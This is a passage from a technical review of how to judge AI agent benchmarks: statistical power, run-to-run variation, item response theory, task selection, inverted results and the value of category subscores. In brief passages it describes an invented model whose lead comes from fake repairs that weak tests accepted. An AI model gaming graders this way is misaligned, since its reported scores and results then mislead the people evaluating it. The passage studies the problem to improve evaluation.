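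N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

where N is the number of tasks, g is the true gap between the two systems, and d is the share of tasks on which they disagree. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and adding 0.84 gives 80% power.

Among the top thirty systems on SWE-bench Verified, neighbours in the ranking typically disagree on 61 of the 500 tasks, so d is about 0.122. The table uses this value for systems tested on the same tasks. For systems tested on separate sets of tasks, it assumes scores around 77%, the average of the top ten. The last column replaces 1.96 with 3.2, roughly the threshold for a pair that is one of 45 being compared.

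| True gap | Own tasks for each system, one pair | Shared tasks, one pair | Shared tasks, one of 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 28,000 | 9,600 | 20,000 |
| 3 points | 3,100 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| 6 points | 770 | 260 | 540 |

The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are nearly enough to detect a 6-point gap in a top ten, which is consistent with the 6.3 points that Dong and colleagues report, but far too few to detect a 3-point gap. Confirming the full 3.6-point gap between first and tenth would take about 1,500 tasks. Confirming the typical 0.2-point gap between neighbours would take about 240,000 tasks in a single paired comparison, or 734,000 by Liu and colleagues' calculation if the systems had separate tasks. It would be impractical to build a benchmark that large to rank two nearly identical systems.

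These numbers are approximate. By Wang's rule of thumb, a paired difference has about the same standard error as a single score, which would raise the shared-task figures by about 45%. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and found that 4 of the 9 pairs fell short of 80% power. Allowing for similarity between questions on the same subject raised the count to 6. SWE-bench Verified may have a similar problem, because its 500 tasks come from only 12 repositories.

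A small benchmark can still separate models that differ widely in performance. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models the same 100 programming tasks and found four tiers. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 20.8 points, with an interval from 16.9 to 25.3. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only 3.6 points, which could be due to chance because the interval, from −1.4 to 9.7, includes zero.

### What repeated runs add

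In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two randomness settings. The best and worst of ten runs by the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The top ten leaderboard entries span 3.6 points, and each is based on a single run, so chance could move a system through much of the top ten.

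The runs diverged early. In one example, two runs of the same model, with the randomness setting at zero, began with the same 93 tokens (word fragments). In one run, the model then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Such variation may account for much of the disagreement between leaderboard entries. In the simpler scaffold, the score of Devstral 2, one of the three models, had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Given that spread, two of its runs should have different outcomes on about 60 of the 500 tasks, about as many as two neighbouring leaderboard entries do. Stronger systems may vary less between runs than Devstral 2, which solved 63.5% of the tasks.

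Suppose that run-to-run variation makes up half the variance of a paired difference on SWE-bench Verified. A single comparison with one run per task would then have 80% power to detect a difference of 4.4 points. Five runs per task would reduce the detectable difference to 3.4 points, and no number of runs could reduce it below 3.1. The benefit could be larger, since Wang finds that variation between runs usually exceeds variation from the choice of tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 already requires five runs per task for official entries, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent scaffolds.

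*OpenGameEval* (2026) ran each of 13 models 16 times on each of 84 game-programming tasks, for 1,344 attempts per model. For the median pair of models, the smallest gap the benchmark can detect with 80% power is still 9.2 points, because there are only 84 tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs of each system, a 2-point improvement takes 9, and a 5-point improvement takes 2. These figures account only for variation between runs. An engineer checking a new scaffold could use nine runs to show that it does 2 points better on these 500 tasks, but those runs would not establish whether it does better on different tasks.

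### An unresolved pair is not a tie

Failing to find a difference between two systems does not show that they are equal. Showing equality requires an interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that would matter. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) tested for both difference and equality on seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They corrected for multiple comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is more lenient than Holm's because it limits the expected share of reported differences that are false, rather than the chance of reporting any false difference.

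In this table, "shown to be close" means that a 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within 10 points either way.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs unresolved | Pairs shown to be close | Gap detected with 80% power, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 21.9% | 21.9% | 6.6 points |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 32.4% | 10.9% | 13.3 points |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 100% | 75.7% | 12.2 points |
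| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 79.8% | 0.2% | 30.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 40.1% | 4.8% | 20.7 points |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | 45 | 67.5% | 2.1% | 24.9 points |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 100% | 47.8% | 22.8 points |

SciCode and the airline tasks both fail to separate most pairs of systems, but for different reasons. On SciCode, scores are so similar that in three quarters of the pairs, the two systems can be shown to be within 10 points of each other. On the airline tasks, almost no pair can be shown to be that close, so large differences between systems could go undetected.

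Some benchmarks have too few tasks to separate any of the systems tested on them. If one system solves every task another solves, the difference is significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test only if the first system also solves at least six more, since a lead of five would occur by chance 6% of the time. Six of AssistantBench's 33 tasks amount to 18.2 percentage points, but the highest and lowest scores are only 15.2 points apart, so the test could not have separated any pair of systems, whichever tasks each one solved.

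Srinivasan and Menzies compare two runs on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The top run cost $171, and a run that cost $34 scored 14.6 points lower. This difference cannot be distinguished from chance, so a buyer has reason to test the cheaper system further, but not to assume that it is just as good.

The top two entries on the full SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 tasks, but they may not be equally good. They solved 378 of the same tasks, and each solved 18 that the other failed. The 95% interval around their gap of zero runs from −2.4 to 2.4 points, so one could still be 2 points better than the other on tasks of this kind. Showing that they are within 1 point of each other would take about 2,800 tasks, even if they remained exactly tied.

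## Task-level analyses: which tasks do the separating

The top two entries on SWE-bench Verified had different results on only 36 of its 500 tasks. They both solved or both failed the other 464, so those tasks did not separate them. Every benchmark has such tasks. Finding the tasks that do separate models helps explain what the benchmark's score spread measures, and it lets designers widen the spread by choosing which tasks to keep.

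### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory gives each system an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, b, on the same scale. In a common version, the chance that a system passes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs from 0 to 1 as ability increases. A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination parameter, a, sets how steep the curve is. When a is 1, a system one unit above the task's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and one a unit below passes 27%. When a is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) adds two parameters, one for lucky guesses and one for tasks that even a very strong agent sometimes fails.

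The Rasch model is a simpler version in which every task has the same a. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted it to agents' results on 250 security tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted pass rates for three tiers of agents were 77%, 61% and 42%. For a task three units easier, the model would predict about 99%, 97% and 94%, which shrinks the gap between the same top and bottom tiers from 35 points to 5.

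The fitted curves use the same grid of passes and failures as the ordinary scores, so they do not show what the ability is. Every agent attempted every CWE-bench task four times, so ranking the agents by fitted ability gives the same order as ranking them by pass rate. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that high fitted ability can come partly from a good scaffold, and that high fitted difficulty can come from strict grading or an impossible task.

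### Why a 50% pass rate separates most

Suppose 100 systems attempt a task once and 50 pass. On that task, each of the 50 that passed ranks ahead of each of the 50 that failed, so the task separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of systems. If 90 pass, it separates only 90 × 10 = 900. The number of separated pairs is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate.

| Pass rate | p(1 − p) | Pairs separated, of 4,950 | Tasks needed to match one task at 50% |
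|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2,500 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 900 | 2.8 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 196 | 12.8 |

Item response theory leads to the same expression. The slope of the logistic curve is a × p(1 − p), so this is how fast the chance of passing rises with ability. A single pass-or-fail result has a variance of p(1 − p). The information that a task gives about a system's ability is the squared slope divided by the variance:

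I(θ) = [a × p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = a² × p(1 − p)

In this formula, p is one system's chance of passing, which can be far from the pass rate across all systems. Suppose the average system has an ability of 0 and the leaders have an ability of 2, with a equal to 1. A task of difficulty 0 gives the most information about the average system, but the leaders pass it 88% of the time. A task of difficulty 2 gives 2.4 times as much information about the leaders, although the average system passes it only 12% of the time.

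The formula also includes a, which is zero when passing a task doesn't depend on ability. If every system passes by coin toss, the pass rate is about 50% and the results vary as much as they can, but they can't be used to tell better systems from worse ones. A task with a 50% pass rate is therefore useful only if the better systems are the ones that pass it.

### Unanimous tasks in Claw-Eval-Live

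*Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 105 tasks in office work and computer repair. Each run gets a completion score from 0 to 1 and passes at 0.80. All 13 models passed 19 of the tasks and all failed another 27, so every difference in pass rate comes from the remaining 59.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70 tasks and Doubao Seed 2.0, the lowest-ranked model, passed 46, a gap of 22.9 percentage points. Deleting the 46 unanimous tasks would leave the two models with 51 and 27 passes out of 59 and widen the gap to 40.7 points. The evidence that Opus is better would be the same. The difference would still be 24 tasks, and McNemar's test would give the same p-value because it counts only the tasks on which two systems disagree.

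Li and colleagues measure a task's discrimination as the standard deviation of its completion scores across the 13 models. Three of the tasks that best separate the models are reconciling an online shop's monthly accounts, auditing how fast a support team answered its customers, and merging several documents. Each requires exact information from several sources, so an agent that skips one source loses much of its score. This suggests that the spread comes partly from differences in thoroughness, which a benchmark of office work should measure.

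A high standard deviation can reflect luck rather than ability, and a task decided by coin toss would have one of the highest values possible. A better check is whether models that succeed on a task also tend to succeed on the others. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.70 between a task and the score for its dimension.

### Hard tasks and discriminating tasks

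*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks that are hard for every agent from tasks that separate strong agents from weaker ones. The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry, based on 21 scenarios. Agents answer the questions by running the simulation program PHREEQC. The table shows five of the scenarios.

| Scenario (questions) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 | Range |
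|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S02 (8) | 63% | 63% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 38 points |
| S05 (10) | 50% | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| S17 (19) | 89% | 95% | 68% | 53% | 47% | 47 points |
| S18 (10) | 100% | 40% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 80 points |
| S21 (10) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 70 points |
| All (200) | 83.5% | 84.0% | 72.5% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 30 points |

S02 and S05 are hard for every agent. S21 is easy for the strongest agents, and agents' scores on it span 70 points. Zhang and colleagues advise designers to use scenarios like S21 to study how performance changes with capability, and scenarios like S02 to find the limits of the best agents.

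They also write that about four scenarios (S04, S17, S18 and S21) account for most of the gap between models, but their own scenario results show a smaller share. These scenarios contain 49 questions, about a quarter of the benchmark. They account for 24 of the 61 questions by which Opus leads GPT-5.1 (39%), and 16 of the 62 by which it leads GPT-5.2 (26%), which is hardly more than their share of the questions.

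A wide range is also a poor guide to how well a scenario ranks the agents. S18 has the widest range of any scenario with more than one question, but Sonnet, which has the best overall score, came third on it with 40%. S21 mostly separates GPT-5.1 from the other agents, including GPT-5.2, which has the same overall score. S17 has a narrower range, but its results correlate at 0.98 with the overall scores, compared with about 0.7 for S18. Chance alone can also produce a wide range. If five equally good agents each had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, their scores on a ten-question scenario would span about 34 points on average.

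### Keeping only mid-range tasks

Running a typical agent on the seven benchmarks that Ndzomga (2026) took from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $800 in total. To reduce this cost, Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. At either end of this range, the variance of a task's pass/fail results, p(1 − p) for pass rate p, is 0.21, or 84% of its maximum. Ndzomga fixed the range before looking at the results, to avoid choosing one that happened to work best on the same data.

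The tests covered those seven benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga always chose the tasks without using the agents under test. Some tests held out one agent, others held out every agent with a given scaffold, and others used early agents to choose tasks for later ones. The last two columns show the Spearman correlation between rankings on the chosen tasks and on the full benchmark, averaged over these tests.

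| Benchmark | Tasks | Mid-range tasks | Tasks saved | Mid-range correlation | Average for random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 56% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 58% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | 70% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 44% | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 67% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
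| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 68% | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| SciCode | 65 | 4 | 94% | 0.74 | 0.36 |

SciCode is the exception because agents fail most of its tasks, which leaves only four in the middle range. Ndzomga advises widening the range when it contains less than 10% of the tasks, and advises against using the method on benchmarks as lopsided as SciCode.

Scores were much harder to predict than ranks. Ndzomga measures score prediction with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² was 0.90 when one agent was held out, 0.65 when a whole scaffold was held out, and 0.54 when a random fifth of the agents were held out. The rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. The Claw-Eval-Live results show how scores can change while ranks stay the same. Deleting the unanimous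 tasks would raise Opus from 67% to 86% and Doubao from 44% to 46%, but every model would keep its place.

The advantage over random selection is clear on τ-bench Airline, CORE-Bench and Online Mind2Web, and small or absent on four of the others. A single random draw can still perform poorly, with a correlation as low as 0.54 on Online Mind2Web. Random tasks may even be better for predicting scores. On OSWorld, *cua-speedrun* (2026) predicted agents' scores from 32 tasks with an average error of 6.0 points when it chose them at random, and 8.1 points when it used a rule inspired by item response theory. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found a similar pattern on DrafterBench, another agent benchmark, where random selection beat several designed methods.

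All these ranking tests use the full benchmark as the standard, so a subset that matched its ranking perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes. Ndzomga argues that ranking agents is more defensible than estimating their absolute capability, because a fault that shifts or stretches all the scores leaves the order intact. This is true, but many faults help some systems more than others. In the invented coding benchmark, for example, the weak tests raised only model A's score, by accepting its fake repairs.

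### What the middle leaves out

The model that leads on the mid-range tasks can also differ from the one that leads on the full set. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks. One model passes 95%, 50% and 10% of them, and another passes 80%, 55% and 15%. The first leads by 1.7 points overall, but the second leads by 5 points on the medium tasks. The Rasch model cannot represent this reversal, because it describes each system by a single number and puts the system with the higher number ahead at every difficulty.

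Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat every benchmark as a choice of how much weight to give each level of difficulty. If much of a company's work is easy, a benchmark made only of medium tasks gives easy tasks too little weight for that company. They prove that if a benchmark has no tasks in some range of difficulty, it can completely miss an improvement confined to that range, however many times each task is run. They examined 25 benchmarks, including some for agents, and found that many have no tasks in large parts of the difficulty scale.

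A benchmark may also include easy tasks because they check something important. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates*, at least 95% of the systems passed each of 28 tasks, and 26 of these tested whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct. A filter for spread would delete them, but a buyer would want to know if an agent failed them. *MemRiskBench* (2026) raises the same objection to Ndzomga's filter, arguing that a shortened safety test should keep covering different risks as well as preserve its ranking of models.

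### When weaker systems beat stronger ones

A task with a good pass rate can still put systems in the wrong order. Qian and colleagues count such inversions, in which a larger model fails a question that a smaller one from the same family passes.

Many inversions happen by chance. If a stronger agent passes a task 60% of the time and a weaker one 50%, then in a single run of each, the stronger agent fails and the weaker one passes 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. GPT-5.2's first place on scenario S05 of PHREEQC-MCQ-200 may be an example, since it got 7 of 10 questions right and Opus got 5 right.

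Inversions that persist across many models are more suspicious. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses them to find faulty questions. If the Rasch model holds, an AI model that passes one question is more likely to pass any other, so no question should correlate negatively with the total score or with other questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues calculated each question's average correlation with the other questions in its benchmark and had experts inspect the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine question-answering benchmarks. In the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

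Models lost points for reasonable behaviour on two of these questions. One asked for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", even though the question wrote prices that way. The other, from a safety benchmark, used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about an actual bird did better.

This screening requires results from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, far more than have been tested on most agent benchmarks. The screening also misses faults that help the strongest systems. In the invented coding benchmark, only A passes the ten tasks with weak tests, and A has the highest total score. Success on these tasks therefore correlates with a high total score, and the tasks appear to separate models very well.

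### An inversion can be a real skill

An inversion may also mean that the weaker model is better at something. In the invented benchmark, A beats B by 60 tasks to 59. If their results overlap as much as possible, B alone solves six web tasks and three office tasks. If A counts as the stronger model, all nine are inversions. A designer who deleted them would increase A's lead from one task to ten and hide B's advantage in web and office work.

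Comparing models within a family makes this less likely, since they usually have similar training, but a small model can still have extra training in one area. Truong and colleagues consider the general case, in which each question depends on several skills. A negative correlation can then arise even if no question is faulty, but by their approximation, correlations remain positive if the skills tend to go together across models and no skill makes any question harder. A specialised skill can therefore easily explain why B beats A on one task, but it is a weaker explanation for a task that goes against the overall order across 60 varied models.

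The leading systems have nearly equal totals, so they can differ on individual tasks only if each one's strengths are balanced by weaknesses elsewhere. Negative correlations between tasks are therefore to be expected when only the leaders are compared.

Checking whether inversions occur in every model family can help show whether they come from the questions or the models. On SIQA, a test of social reasoning, the figures from Qian and colleagues imply inversion rates of 11% to 13% in all four of their families, which suggests that the questions are responsible. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the rate is about 8% for Qwen3 and below 1% for Llama. That difference could reflect something about the Qwen3 models, although the smaller Llama model solves so few hard problems that it has little chance to beat the larger one. Someone still has to inspect a particular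 task and its grader to decide whether the task is faulty.

### When designers select for spread

If designers choose tasks because they spread the models out, the resulting spread mainly shows that the selection worked. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) defines a benchmark's validity by how well its questions discriminate among the leading models. Under that definition, designers could make any benchmark more valid by deleting the tasks that don't spread the models out. *SSP-Bench* (2026) also selects questions with a high p(1 − p), but it lists validity and discrimination as separate properties, which is the better approach.

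The damage depends on the selection rule. The mid-range filter uses only the number of systems that pass a task, so it doesn't single out any system. Rules based on which systems pass can create a ranking. For example, *OmniStepBench* (2026) removes single-step tasks that Qwen3.5-27B solves in all three attempts, which puts that model at a disadvantage against an equally good one.

Li and colleagues chose their 105 public tasks from 157 candidates. They began with an order of the top models from a pilot test, and picked the set of tasks on which pairs of models most often followed that order, counting ties as agreement. They also required at least one task from every family of tasks, and left out tasks that every pilot model passed or every one failed. (The pilot's pass rule was more lenient, which is why 46 unanimous tasks remain under the public rule.)

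Such a rule can create a lead between two equally good models. As a simplified example, suppose that of 157 candidate tasks, each model solves 15 that the other fails. The designer decides that one model ranks first and drops 52 tasks, starting with the 15 that contradict this order. If the other 37 are chosen at random, the first model keeps about 11 of its 15 wins and the second keeps none. The first model now leads by more than 10 percentage points, and an 11 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.001 by McNemar's test. With more pilot models, the effect on any one pair is smaller because each task has to fit the chosen order for many pairs at once. But Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by only three tasks on the public release, so the selection could account for that lead if both were in the pilot.

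Even a neutral filter can increase the influence of the wrong ability. The five models in the earlier example are equally good at programming but format 90% to 99.9% of their tool calls correctly. On tasks with one tool call, their average pass rate is 96% and their scores span 10 points. On tasks with 20 calls, the average is 56% and the scores span 86 points. The 30–70% rule would discard the one-call tasks and keep the 20-call tasks, so differences in benchmark scores would reflect formatting even more.

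*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) simulated a related problem: how leaked questions affect which benchmarks are selected. It artificially raised the scores of a random 30% of models on one subject of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. A selection rule that prioritises results that can't be predicted from other tests then moved this subject from 57th choice to about 10th, while another rule moved it from 3rd to about 14th. Contamination can therefore make a test more or less likely to be selected, depending on the method.

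### Held-out models and later models

Designers can check whether a selected set of tasks also separates models that had no part in the selection. When Qian and colleagues shortened their benchmarks, the spread in scores among the 11 models used for selection nearly doubled. They also tested three held-out Qwen2.5 base models. The range of these models' scores grew from 43 to 50 points, the gap between the larger two grew from 17 to 28 points, and the larger models still scored higher. The wider spread therefore extended beyond the original 11 models, though this was a mild test because those 11 included three other Qwen2.5 models.

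Questions selected using one group of models can separate new models well without reproducing the full benchmark's ranking of them. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) chose sets of 100 questions and tested them on the Qwen3 family. When the selection also used Qwen3 results, the rankings exactly matched the full-benchmark rankings on five benchmarks. When it used Qwen2.5 results, the questions chosen from MATH, a mathematics test, still separated the Qwen3 models well, but Kendall's tau with the full ranking was only 0.75.

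In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected knowledge questions about Taiwan that at least one of seven models answered incorrectly. To check this method, they repeated the selection with six models at a time and tested the one left out. They report that the held-out models ranked the same as on the full set, though their table shows two models with close scores swapping places. Being in the selection pool also seems to lower a model's score slightly. Gemma 4 31B scored 61.3% on questions selected without it and 59.0% on the published set, which was selected using all seven models.

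None of these checks can detect a fault that the new models share with the old ones. Suppose a sixth model had the same programming ability as the others and formatted 93% of its tool calls correctly. It would pass 23% of the 20-call tasks, which would rank it between the models that format 95% and 90% correctly, and the held-out test would appear to succeed. Held-out models provide evidence of validity only when their order is known independently of the benchmark.

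Testing later models shows how long a selection of tasks remains useful. On Terminal-Bench, the number of agents doubled in three and a half months, and Ndzomga's method still ranked the new agents almost as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.975. But the method reselected the tasks as each agent arrived, and Ndzomga warns that a sudden jump in capability could make an old selection useless. The questions in OpenTWBench aged much faster. The seven original models scored between 47% and 75%, but within six weeks 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard scored above that range, the best at 91.6%.

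Claw-Eval-Live is designed for quarterly updates that repeat the task selection as models improve. If each release keeps the tasks that separate the models available at the time, a steady score spread across releases will not show that the models are still as far apart as before. Checking that would require keeping some tasks in every release, even if they no longer separate the models.

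## Category results: specialised strengths and the limits of the average

Designers often sort their tasks into categories and report that different systems lead in different ones. They may take this as a sign that the benchmark detects specialised strengths. But chance alone also produces different category leaders. Suppose five equally good models take a benchmark with eight categories, and no category ends in a tie. Each model has a one in five chance of leading any category, so the probability that a single model leads all eight is

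5 × (1/5)^8 = 1/78,125

On average, about four of the five models would lead at least one category.

Even a model that is better at everything will usually lose some categories. If one model has a 65% chance of solving each task, its four rivals each have a 60% chance, and each category has 20 tasks, the better model leads any given category only about a third of the time. It would lead all eight categories in about one of every 8,000 runs of the benchmark. So on almost any benchmark with small categories, no model will win every category, whether or not the models have different strengths.

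The published results quoted in the first section look less striking against this baseline. On OfficeEval, the top two models each lead four of the eight skill categories, which is the most likely result if a coin toss decides each category. In *Dual Exam*, GPT 6 Astra leads 9 of 15 categories among 10 systems. If all ten were equally good, some system would lead nine or more categories only about three times in 100,000. So Astra's results are good evidence that it is better overall, but the six categories it lost are weak evidence that other systems specialise in them.

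### Testing whether a strength is real

Statisticians describe specialisation as an interaction between model and category. A category score has several parts:

score = overall average + model effect + category effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is how much better or worse a model does across all categories, and the category effect is how easy a category is for all models. The interaction is a model's strength or weakness in a category beyond these two effects, and it should reappear on new tasks of the same kind.

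The table compares invented models A and B. The margins are for 95% intervals and ignore the pairing of tasks.

| Category | A | B | A's lead | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (50 tasks) | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 17.5 points |
| Web (30) | 40% | 60% | −20 points | 24.8 points |
| Office (20) | 40% | 55% | −15 points | 30.6 points |

B leads two categories, but both leads could be due to chance. A's lead in coding just exceeds its margin.

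A test for interaction asks whether the three gaps could all be estimates of the same gap:

Q = sum over categories of (gap − average gap)² / SE²

Here SE is the standard error of each gap, and the average gives more weight to the more precise gaps. Q is about 8.2 for A and B. If the true gap were the same in every category, Q would be at least that large only 1.6% of the time, so A and B probably have different strengths, even though their totals are nearly equal. But if an analyst had picked this pair from the six possible ones because its profile looked unusual, the p-value would need to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.8%, and 1.6% would not be enough.

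An interaction can also come from a fault in one category. For example, A's whole lead over B in coding comes from the fake repairs that weak tests accepted. The statistical test cannot distinguish a coding specialist from a model that exploits the coding grader.

Another check is to split each category's tasks in half and see whether the same profile of strengths appears in both halves. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, did this with a test for future primary school teachers. They used the answers of several thousand people to build three short versions, each with 10 mathematics and 10 science questions of similar difficulty. On the first version, 384 people scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, but only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science on the second version. Another 373 people scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science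 on the first version, and only 49% of them did better in science on the second.

The difference between 68% and 49% partly reflects the questions, since people averaged 6.5 in mathematics and 5.7 in science. The second group's apparent strength in science was almost useless for predicting which subject they would do better in. Agent benchmarks also commonly have ten tasks per category, and leading a category on one may be no better evidence of a special strength than those 373 people's scores were.

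### When a category score adds to the total

Even a repeatable category score may be redundant. If the total score already predicts how well a model does on office work, a separate office score adds nothing. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes that a subscore, meaning a score on one part of a test, is worth reporting only if it predicts the person's true subscore better than the total does. The true subscore is the average the person would get over many equivalent versions of that part.

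Haberman measures each prediction of the true subscore by the proportion by which it reduces mean squared error, compared with guessing that everyone is average. This proportion equals the subscore's reliability when the prediction uses the observed subscore, and the squared correlation between the total and the true subscore when it uses the total. A small category can fail this comparison because its own score is noisy, while the total is more precise and measures nearly the same thing.

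The table applies the criterion to the full version of the teachers' test, with 30 questions per subject, and to the four invented models.

| Test | Category | Accuracy of category score | Accuracy of total | Adds value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' test | Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
| | Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| | Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
| | Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |
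| Invented benchmark | Coding | 0.94 | 0.88 | Yes |
| | Web | 0.73 | 0.84 | No |
| | Office | 0.46 | above 1 | No |

Accuracy cannot exceed 1, but the formula can produce a higher value when a category score is very noisy. Sinharay and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the category score adds no value. On the invented benchmark, the total predicts a typical model's performance on new web or office tasks better than the category score does.

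Most subscores on real tests add no value beyond the total score. Sinharay examined 25 tests in 2010 and found that 16 had no subscore that added value. In simulations, a subscore needed roughly 20 questions and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correction for noise, to add value. The categories that test designers choose can also fail to match distinct abilities. Experts divided a test of computer and information skills into seven areas, but a factor analysis found only one ability, so the testing organisation reports a single score.

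Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, offer a shortcut that they fitted to simulated tests:

value ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × corrected correlation with the rest of the test

A ratio above 1 means the subscore adds value. By this equation, a category with a reliability of 0.90 adds value if its corrected correlation with the rest is below about 0.91. If the reliability is 0.60, the correlation must be below about 0.68.

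A category score that fails on its own can still improve an estimate when combined with the total score. In one worked example, a candidate scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics, against an average of 19.4, but her total score is close to average. The mathematics score alone gives an estimate of 13.1 for her true mathematics score, the total alone gives 18.3, and a weighted combination of the two gives 14.4. A benchmark designer could combine scores in the same way when a model has a surprising result in a small category.

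These methods are difficult to apply to agents because they rely on estimated reliabilities and correlations, and many agent benchmarks have only about ten systems to estimate them from, while a school test may have thousands of candidates. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's method does not allow for the sampling error in these estimates. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, supplies statistical tests that do. The invented benchmark has four models, so its results only illustrate the arithmetic.

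### How many abilities benchmark scores contain

Researchers have also asked whether scores on whole benchmarks for coding, mathematics and computer use reflect separate abilities or mostly one. They usually use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations between scores, or the related method of principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

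In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variation in benchmark scores. It looks like general capability because it gives a positive weight to every benchmark listed, including science questions, programming and games. The second component has only borderline statistical significance. It rises with scores on agent tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and falls with scores on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-ranking models on this component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all OpenAI models.

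Later results make it less likely that this component is a fluke. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's results in those two subjects with its general level. Across most generations, Claude models did better at software engineering than expected from their general level, and worse at mathematics. The mathematics gap was small for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so it may be closing.

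Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large general component. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs most tasks, so improving it improves everything. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Both would produce similar tables. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

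The general component is also large partly because the models span several years. Newer models beat much older ones on almost any test, which makes all the benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI finds that the benchmarks on its site have a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between categories. It warns that both figures depend heavily on the range of release dates.

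In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tries to remove the effect of time from the scores of 96 model configurations, each tested on all of 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The first of three extracted factors accounts for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Adjusting every score for the model's release date lowers this to 59.6%, but the interval around the 14.9-point drop (−5.3 to 32.7 points) includes zero.

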